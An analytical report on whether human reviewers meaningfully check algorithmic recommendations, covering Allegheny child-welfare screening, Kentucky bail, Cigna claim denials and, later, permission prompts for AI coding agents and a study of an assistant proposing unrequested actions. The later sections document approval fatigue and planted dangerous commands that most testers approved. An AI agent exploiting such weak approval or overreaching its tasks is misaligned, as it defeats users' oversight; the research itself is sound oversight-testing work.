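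Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will reoffend violently, and the results influence parole decisions. Journalists reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm in 3.2% of cases. This override rate is lower than VioGén's, even though RisCanvi's users can reportedly move a result down as well as up. A fair comparison would count only the increases in both systems, which could only widen the gap. Even that comparison wouldn't show that prison staff agreed with their software more than the police did, because the two groups assess different people and answer to different managers.

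## Strong defaults that officials often overrode

Requiring officials to justify an override or get approval for it is not enough to keep overrides rare. Polish clerks had to type a justification to change a profile, and they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. But staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from about a third of the software's strongest recommendations, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Judges in Kentucky rejected more than half of the recommendations to release defendants without money bail, although they had to give a reason.

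### The Allegheny hotline

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that the county's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year. When a teacher or relative reports a concern about a child, staff question the caller, look up the family in the county's database, and either send the report for investigation ("screen in") or take it no further ("screen out"), according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The county can't investigate every report, and investigations burden families.

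Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the software uses records of benefits, criminal justice, health and earlier child-welfare cases to predict how likely each child is to be the subject of another call and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score for any child in the report.

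If any child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still screen it out if a supervisor approves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes Allegheny County as saying that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions", and that workers' willingness to use their own judgement leaves the tool with few, if any, unintended harms. Other organisations instead cite low override rates as evidence that staff agree with the software.

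De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded reports that left staff no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate. After the tool arrived, staff screened in 66% of the reports with the mandatory label and screened out the other 34%, which is the override rate. By the earlier formula, staff must have examined at least 34% of these reports and acted on at least 34% of their disagreements. Staff may have disagreed more often than the override rate suggests, because a report counts as an acceptance if a worker wanted to screen it out and the supervisor refused.

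The tool did change decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which reports from before its introduction would have qualified for the label. Staff had screened in 58% of those, and they screened in 71% of qualifying reports afterwards. By the calculation used for the hospital defaults, about 18% of the later acceptances were default-dependent, compared with 47% for the pre-ticked hepatitis C test. The 18% includes the effect of the score, which gave staff new information, as well as the effect of the approval rule.

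### What staff did with wrong scores

For part of this period, some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros by mistake. The software could therefore treat a family with a long record as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but a few were far off. The fault in effect tested how people responded to wrong scores on real reports about children, which no researcher could ethically have done on purpose.

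De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Staff screened in 57% of the reports mistakenly labeled mandatory, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels. They overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, which means they overrode fewer than 34% of the correct ones. In signal detection theory, this is a sensitivity of more than 0.2, well below the 1 of the invented reviewers in the earlier table. But many of the wrong labels were probably near misses, such as a score of 17 shown as 18, and a worker could reasonably treat reports with those two scores alike.

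Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited these families and accepted more than half of those whose scores were too low for services, but only 15% of the others. General caution among staff evidently doesn't fully explain the extra investigations.

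Across most of the score range, staff screened in reports with overestimated scores about as often as other reports with the same displayed score. In the highest range, they screened in fewer of the overestimated reports, even though overriding there could require a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a different pattern in Maryland, where clerical errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

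One result suggests that the approval rule had little effect. Staff screened in reports that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If having to ask a supervisor had discouraged many overrides, staff would likely have screened in these reports more often when the label appeared.

The comparison isn't a clean test of friction, because the fault didn't affect families at random. It turned real entries into zeros, so it mainly affected families who had records, and staff may have had other reasons to worry about those families. The recalculated scores could also include facts learned later, such as De-Arteaga and colleagues' example of a change in who staff believe harmed the child. If investigations added such facts to the records, some investigated reports would look as if staff had spotted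 an underestimate when they hadn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the fault did.

The label may also have misled staff in the study. Staff screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled reports, but only about 30% of the reports that had a displayed score of 11 to 15 and were not underestimates. If the wrongly labelled reports were in fact like these, the label nearly doubled the chance of an investigation.

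### Kentucky's presumption of release

A Kentucky judge usually sets bail by telephone within a day of an arrest. A court employee called a pretrial officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within a few minutes. If the judge requires money, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. From March 2011 to June 2013, the score ran from 0 to 24, and the officer told the judge only whether it was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high.

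In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges now had to give a reason for requiring money from a low- or moderate-risk defendant. This requirement resembled the Polish rule, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024).

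In a report for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, an override rate of 63%. Albright estimates that the law raised release without money bail by 15 percentage points from about 31%, which implies a somewhat lower override rate of roughly 54%. The rates may differ because the first describes the median judge and the second the average case. The Intercept (2020) reports that the law's effect faded. Release without money bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that rise had gone by 2016. The hospital defaults with at least a year of data showed no such decline.

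The law had an even smaller effect on how many people left jail before trial. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Many of the people whom judges newly released without money bail could presumably have paid bail before the law.

The table shows roughly how often judges overrode the same recommendation for different defendants. The figures come from adding Albright's estimates of the law's effect to the earlier rates.

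| Defendants | Released without money bail before the law | Estimated rise in percentage points | Approximate override rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 | 25% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | 72% |
| White | 31% | 17.5 | 51% |
| Black | 30% | 9.4 | 61% |

The baselines by race seem to include the 10% of cases rated high risk, so the last two override rates may be a percentage point or two too high.

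Judges overrode the recommendation almost three times as often for people just below the high-risk cut-off as for people with no risk factors. The recommendation under the law was the same for both groups, and giving a reason for an override took the same amount of time. Judges were evidently still deciding for themselves how much risk to accept.

Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the law's unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis accounted for each judge's response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. Stevenson also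 found that judges with mostly white defendants became more lenient after the law. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes an earlier paper by Albright in which judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk.

Local practice still varied widely years later. *Justice on a Budget* reports that in 2018 judges released 17% of defendants without financial conditions in Boyd County and 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County. Both counties had the same law, but the figures cover all defendants, so part of the gap may reflect different levels of risk.

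### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most new tools introduce a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, so either could change decisions. In Kentucky, judges had the risk levels before they received recommendations. If a recommendation only informs judges, one based on a risk level they already know should not change their decisions.

Albright tested this by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, judges were 13.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants without money bail if they were just below the cut-off than if they were just above it. Only the lower-scoring group had the recommendation, but it also had a milder label, "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer previous felony convictions. Before the law, when neither group had a recommendation, the gap was 6.1 points. It therefore grew by 7.6 points,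 nearly half of the 16% rate among those just above the cut-off.

That calculation assumes that judges had always heard the risk level, but hearing it was optional before the law. To estimate how often they had heard it, Albright used the lower cut-off, between "low" and "moderate", where the law recommended release on both sides. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after. If the label had the same effect in both periods, judges had heard it in about 81% of cases before the law (6.7/8.3). Correcting for this reduces the effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2. Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, puts the effect at 30% to 40% of the earlier rate for such borderline cases.

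In another check, she looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a score, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. Something other than information about risk must have changed the judges' decisions.

Albright favours blame as the explanation, but her results can't distinguish it from friction, because the law introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason at the same time and applied both only to people at low or moderate risk. Judges may also have taken the legislature's view as advice. The combined effect was about 15 points, so friction can account for at most about a third of the acceptances.

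### Why these officials kept overriding

Officials in both places were already making these decisions before they received recommendations. Before the law recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, Kentucky judges had been granting it to about a third. According to Albright, a cut-off score of 4 rather than 14 would have matched existing practice. As with the British pension default, the recommendation was far from what most people would have chosen. In Allegheny, staff had been screening out 42% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, so an override rate of 34% is not surprising.

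Earlier decisions of this kind are better evidence of what officials think than an override log, because no default influenced them. The Polish ministry had no such decisions, since clerks had never sorted people into these profiles before the software did. Neither study measured officials' opinions directly or compared experienced staff with newcomers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that training without the tool helped staff notice wrong scores, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

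Blame can also encourage overrides, depending on which decision looks worse if it goes wrong. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if

P(m) / P(d) > c(d) / c(m)

where P(m) is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released without money bail, and P(d) is the chance that money bail will keep him in jail. The costs to the judge's reputation are c(m) for misconduct after a lenient decision and c(d) for detention. Suppose P(d) is 50%, and the judge would suffer ten times as much for misconduct as for detention. She sets money bail whenever she thinks the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, her limit rises to 10%. She now releases someone with an 8% risk, but still overrides the recommendation for someone with a 15% risk.

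This explains how officials can often override a recommendation that still changes many of their decisions. Kentucky's judges are elected, and the society's announcement, *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), attributes their departures from the recommendations to political pressure to look tough on crime. By Albright's account, the study most like hers is about American immigration officers, whose release rate halved after their agency removed release recommendations from its software. But the agency changed the predictions at the same time, and neither study measured blame.

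In Allegheny, fear of blame should have discouraged overrides. If a child comes to harm after staff screened out a report with a mandatory label, the record shows that they went against the software. The override rate may have been high partly because the county couldn't investigate many more reports than it already did. Staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was because the agency investigates as many cases as it has resources for. To accept every recommendation, staff would have had to turn away other reports they thought more urgent. Supervisors also took some of the responsibility when they approved an exception, whereas a Polish clerk who typed a justification was the only person named on it. The study didn't test either explanation.

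Staff in Allegheny also knew things that the score left out. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the correct records when the software had turned them into zeros. The study provides the most direct evidence for this explanation, because staff departed more from scores that were wrong. The study can't show whether the call or the database alerted them. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool didn't explain its scores. Seeing the inputs might have helped staff spot the fault or persuaded them not to check the original records.

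Kentucky judges heard details of the alleged offence, many of which the score didn't include, but Albright's records don't show what the officer and the judge discussed. Judges may also worry about how relying on the score makes them look. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges use scores that can misrepresent a defendant's risk and so undermine the legitimacy of those who rely on them.

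Polish clerks could change a recommendation by changing the questionnaire answers, but officials in Allegheny and Kentucky had no easy way to change one except by overriding it. The Allegheny software took its inputs from the county's records, and in Kentucky the pretrial officer calculated the score before speaking to the judge by phone. Some of the gap between the override rates may therefore come from disagreements that were logged as overrides in the American systems but that Polish clerks could settle by changing the answers.

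The effort of giving a reason probably matters too, but neither study varied it. Kentucky's judges could give theirs in two words to someone already on the phone, while Polish clerks had to type theirs under severe time pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't measure how long staff waited for a supervisor or how often one refused. Kentucky could have tested how much the effort matters by asking some randomly chosen judges to write down their reasons.

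## Review times and planted errors as tests of approval

Officials in Allegheny and Kentucky overrode recommendations often enough to show that many of them were using their own judgment. When overrides are rare, an organisation needs other evidence that its reviewers look at the cases and can recognise a bad recommendation. It can measure how long they spend on each decision, since that time limits how much they can have read, or it can plant errors and count how many they catch.

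### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known figures on review time come from Cigna, an American health insurer. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna handles claims for some cheaper tests and treatments through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list for that procedure, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, to be turned down. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical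 directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former employee said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

Here, an override would be a medical director deciding to pay a claim that the software had marked for denial. Nobody has published the override rate, but a 2014 planning document suggests that Cigna expected it to be low. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. It could hardly have based that estimate on the list alone if it had expected its doctors to reverse many of the denials.

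The number of decisions can show that reviews were superficial even if nobody timed them. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who spent 340 working hours on nothing else would have had about ten seconds per claim. Reading each file for two minutes would have taken about 4,000 hours. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow.

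ProPublica describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain whose physician ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was justified.

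A single case chosen by journalists can't show how often the denials were wrong, and neither can appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, 4% of all denials would be found wrong, but nobody would have checked the 95% that weren't appealed. A House committee's letter to Cigna mentioned a reversal rate of about 80%, but ProPublica explains that this figure was for prior authorisations, which patients request before treatment.

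### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give ProPublica further details. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was a simple process that sped up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports a statement from Cigna that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

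Cigna says on its fact page about PxDx that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It describes the software as "simple sorting technology" that matches codes.

These figures count against the charge that PxDx mostly denies claims, but they don't explain the 1.2-second average. If the software pays 94% of claims without involving a doctor, the medical directors see only the remaining 6%. ProPublica's average covers denials, so quick approvals of straightforward claims can't have lowered it. Dividing the doctors' time by all the claims in the process would have given an average of about 0.07 seconds. As with override rates, interpreting the average requires knowing which cases it includes.

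### Why an average time can mislead

Pre-sorting can make a careful reviewer's average review time look hasty. Suppose software sorts 1,000 benefit claims into 950 simple ones and 50 difficult ones, and a caseworker sees them all. She spends one second confirming each simple claim and five minutes on each difficult one. Her average is 16 seconds per claim, although she spent more than four hours on the difficult claims. If the software approved the simple claims itself, her average would rise to five minutes without any change in how she handled the difficult ones.

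Sorting also puts similar cases together, so one judgement may reasonably apply to all of them. A medical director who receives 50 claims for the same test with the same diagnosis might think for a minute about whether the test is ever useful for that condition and then sign all 50, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. This is the best defence of a short average, but it holds only if the codes contain everything about the patient that matters. Van Terheyden's claim failed the code check, and the outside reviewer approved it after reading his record.

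The average still limits how many cases could have had a long review. Review times can't be negative, so the share of cases that took at least *t* seconds can be no more than the average divided by *t*. With an average of 1.2 seconds, doctors spent a minute or more on at most 2% of the 300,000 denials, or 6,000, and five minutes or more on at most 0.4%.

An average review time of 1.2 seconds per denial can't show whether Cigna's doctors read any of the claims. If every denial took 1.2 seconds, they read none. But the average would be the same if most denials took 0.2 seconds, the speed a former Cigna doctor described, and about one in 60 took a full minute. In that case, the doctors could have been scanning each batch for anything unusual and checking what they found. To distinguish the two possibilities, an organisation would have to publish the spread of review times, or at least the share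 of cases in which the reviewer opened the file.

A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review than a very short one is of careless review. A reviewer who leaves a case open while she answers the phone will appear thorough, and if an office sets a minimum time per case, its staff may just wait before they click.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because, by the patients' own account, doctors used the system to issue the denials. The court held that the plans' plain language did not allow this reading, under which an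 algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The court also considered a California law that lets only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. It reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even have overseen the algorithm. At least in this court, review time is therefore part of the legal test of whether a person made the decision.

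At this stage of a case, however, a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the court hasn't found that Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds. It also ruled for Cigna on some points. It dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also found no genuine dispute that PxDx had never processed a claim from three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and these three had no such letters.

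In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions about these patients broke federal benefits law. The case is still some way from trial. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October to argue that they should represent a wider class. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and is also defending a similar class action in Connecticut. If those pages include the times for individual batches, they could show how far the average misrepresents what the doctors did.

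### How a planted-error test works

In a planted-error test, the tester inserts recommendations known to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. This improves on the override rate because the tester knows the right answer. A reviewer who accepts an ordinary recommendation may have good reasons to agree with it, but one who accepts a plainly wrong recommendation missed the error, didn't know enough to recognise it, or noticed it and let it through. The miscalculated scores in Allegheny were an accidental test of this kind.

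The result can be combined with the override rate to estimate how often the software is wrong. Let *e* be the share of all recommendations that are wrong. As before, *H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and right ones that reviewers override. The override rate over all recommendations shown is then

O = eH + (1 − e)F

and solving for the software's error rate gives

e = (O − F) / (H − F)

Two offices could each override 3% of recommendations and wrongly reject 1% of the correct ones, but differ only in how many planted errors they catch.

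| | Planted errors caught | Estimated share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 60% | 3.4% | 14 |
| Second office | 15% | 14.3% | 121 |

Both managers could report that staff accept 97% of the software's recommendations, but in the second office about one in eight of the accepted recommendations is wrong.

The calculation depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught far more wrong digits than errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A test that used only wrong digits would have made the reviewers look much better at catching errors than they were. The estimate is also sensitive to *F*. If the first office wrongly rejected 2% of correct recommendations instead of 1%, its estimated error rate would fall from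 3.4% to 1.7%. A tester therefore needs to include recommendations known to be correct, as well as planted errors, to measure *F*.

When a recommendation is written text, it can be hard to decide what counts as catching an error. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary-care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. Suppose a draft tells a patient to keep taking a drug she should stop. One doctor might add a friendly opening line and send it, so the patient still gets the bad advice. Another might delete the whole draft because she dislikes its tone, removing the error without noticing it. Counting edited drafts would credit both doctors with catching the error. The tester has to read the final messages to see whether the error is still there, and perhaps ask the doctors what they noticed.

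### Permission prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent is software that writes code and runs commands on the user's machine to carry out an instruction. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. It describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them.

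By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the agent's plans for doing a task. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve permission prompts by reflex.

The comparison shows that these users are willing to reject what the agent proposes, but it is weaker evidence that they don't read the permission prompts, because plans may deserve rejection more often. A plan involves choices the user probably has opinions about, such as which part of a program to rewrite, and an agent can easily misunderstand what she wanted. Rejecting a plan early may also save her hours of correcting the result. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are for routine commands, and a user who read every one might still approve 97%.

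The 97% also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt because of users' settings. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission prompts. On most of the screens described so far, only rejecting takes extra effort. Here approving also takes a click each time, and many users avoided those clicks by approving commands in advance.

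These rules make the remaining figure harder to interpret. If people exempted only safe commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier on average, and careful users would reject more of them. The more impatient users may also have switched the prompts off, leaving a more careful group to answer them. Both effects would lower the approval rate, yet it was higher in the later article than in the earlier one. The agent may have improved between the two articles, or people may have become more used to saying yes.

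### The dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a purpose-built environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could not cause harm because only the text had changed.

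The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Of the testers shown a command they should have refused, 86% approved it. This is strong evidence that approval in that setting was a poor indicator of whether a command was safe. The approval rate alone could not have revealed this, because it would be just as high if all the commands were harmless.

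Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but each session contained only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, or their tasks may have produced long runs of similar commands. Anthropic could check this by comparing long sessions in which the dangerous command came early with long sessions in which it came late. If testers still did much better when it came early, fatigue would be the more likely explanation.

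Because each person got only one command, the test also can't show how the failures were distributed. Perhaps about one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or perhaps everyone read about one prompt in seven. In the first case a company could look for the careful reviewers and give them the dangerous work, while in the second it would do better to ask everyone fewer questions. Levy and colleagues gave each clinician many wrong labels, so they could see how widely the clinicians differed.

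Anthropic had an interest in finding that people answered prompts poorly, because it published the figures in an announcement that an automated check would replace most of the prompts. The company also decided what counted as clearly dangerous. An independent team should repeat the test before anyone treats 13.6% as a general estimate, though this is no reason to dismiss the figures.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably lowered the catch rate. Developers have more reason to read a command that would delete their own files. Some testers may have recognised the command and approved it because they thought damage to a temporary environment didn't matter. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

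Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as users in general do, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, where zero means that a person can't tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they also rejected hardly any harmless commands late in a session, they may have been as able as before to tell the difference and only less inclined to reject commands. A break might restore attention if their sensitivity fell, but if they were only less inclined to reject commands, the company would need to give people a reason to interrupt their work.

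### A test with everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study from the same month, tested people who don't write software. Yan recruited 121 Americans online and analysed the answers of 113. Yan was the sole author and had no sponsor or institution, so no ethics board reviewed the study, but Yan registered the main analyses in advance.

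Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. It proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 proposals that went beyond the tasks, or 40%, and rejected about 6% of the necessary ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two kinds of action, of about 1.8.

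| | Anthropic | Yan, people asked about every action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Wrong actions shown to each person | 1 | 7 of 18 |
| Wrong actions rejected | 13.6% | 60% |
| Acceptable actions rejected | Unknown | 6% |

This does not show that ordinary people supervise software better than professional testers do. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's were coding. Yan's participants also read sentences about lounge passes rather than technical commands. Before the simulated day began, they had answered questions about whether an assistant should be allowed to spend money or read private information, which may have made them more wary.

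The frequency of wrong actions probably matters too, because someone who sees one every two or three prompts has a reason to keep reading. After approving 50 harmless commands in a row, the same person would have learned that approving is safe, much as the participants in Roth and colleagues' experiment learned from a handful of good results. Real errors are usually rare, so a test that plants many of them is likely to overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

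Participants in Yan's study also didn't see all the unrequested actions as errors. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls from 40% to 32%. Anthropic's test has less of this problem, because few people want a dangerous command run on their computer.

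Rejecting took no more effort than approving in Yan's study, so effort can't explain why people approved these actions. Time pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because people who had to decide on every action took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, which is enough time to read a sentence.

In a second group, 44 people answered only ten prompts each, because the system had automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions. They spent 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per prompt. They spent longer per prompt than the first group but approved slightly more of the actions that went too far, at 46%. Pre-sorting may explain the longer average. If the first group spent the same 120 seconds on those ten prompts, it spent less than three seconds on each of the other eight. Removing those eight easy cases would then have raised the average by half without anyone reading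 more carefully.

Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not help the second group catch more, so this result does not support the argument for fewer prompts. However, a difference of six percentage points between groups of this size could easily be chance. The result also does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions, because 18 prompts are too few to make anyone very tired.

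### Approving what one had ruled out

The third group in Yan's study comes closest to showing people approving things they disagreed with. Before the day began, its 35 members each set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always do it, should ask first or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond its tasks, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%.

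In 56 of Yan's cases, the assistant asked permission to do something the participant had earlier said an assistant should never do. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one of these requests. They approved 24 in total, all of which an approval log would count as agreement.

Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A person can object to an assistant reading bank records in general but accept it for planning a trip. Others may have felt they had already been careful by choosing "ask". Yan did not collect their reasons, and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. The group's high approval rate is also hard to compare with the others', because its members saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back for a decision. Yan added some members later without random assignment, but the group had blocked fewer unrequested actions than the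 others even before then.

People in all three groups said they felt in control, even though one group let through noticeably more than the others. This matches what the surgeons in Michigan and the patients in Philadelphia said about their defaults, and it gives organisations a reason to test their reviewers instead of asking them how carefully they review.

### Separating inattention from ignorance

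A low catch rate doesn't show why reviewers missed the errors. To find out, an organisation could later show them the errors they had accepted, mixed with correct recommendations, and ask whether each was right. If they recognised 90% of the errors when asked but had stopped only 14% in their normal work, they knew enough to catch them but either hadn't checked the recommendations or hadn't acted on what they saw. If they recognised only 20%, the organisation would need better-trained reviewers, and changing the screen would help little. Neither Anthropic nor Yan included this step.

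A test with planted errors could help distinguish reviewers who don't look from reviewers who notice an error but don't act, if rejection were made easier for a randomly chosen half of them. Suppose caseworkers who must type a reason for rejecting a recommendation catch 14% of planted errors, and those who can reject with one click catch 40%. The difference of 26 percentage points would be the effect of the typing and of having a written reason on file. A log of overrides alone could not show this effect, because the additional overrides might be rejections of correct recommendations.

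In live work, somebody has to intercept the planted errors before they do harm. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the words on the screen. A benefits office could plant false recommendations in invented files, but its caseworkers might recognise the files, or start looking for them and read real cases more closely. Regular tests might therefore improve the reviewing they are meant to measure. An office may well want that, but the catch rate would no longer describe how its staff worked before the tests.

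Planted errors also have to be indisputably wrong, because a reviewer who accepts a debatable recommendation may simply agree with it. Many decisions in benefits offices and courts have no indisputable answer. A caseworker who catches every false income figure may still follow the software whenever a claim could reasonably go either way, and planted errors can't measure how often she does.

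## Interface changes and rules meant to make acceptance deliberate

An organisation whose reviewers miss most planted errors can change the screen so that accepting a recommendation takes some thought. It might make reviewers wait for the recommendation, choose between two unselected options, or explain whichever answer they give. These changes slow reviewers down even when the software is right. A fair trial therefore has to count the errors reviewers catch, the good recommendations they reject, and the extra time they take.

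### Designs that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person reason about it. Doctors used checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis in this way, and researchers later applied the idea to AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early test with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions.

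Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give an answer first, which they could then revise. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
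| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would alone have raised it by almost five, so participants must have lost about five points on the questions where the AI was right. This loss is only a rough estimate because the figures are rounded and adjusted. If it is about right, the same designs would lower overall accuracy with any software that is wrong less than about one time in five.

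The 30-second delay would add more than eight hours of waiting a month for a caseworker who handles 1,000 recommendations. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, although their trust in the AI and wish to use the system were not clearly lower. Across all the designs, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that let the most errors through.

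Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. The difference is clear for the complete answer, which includes both the ingredient and its replacement, but the two groups gained similar amounts in spotting the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points).

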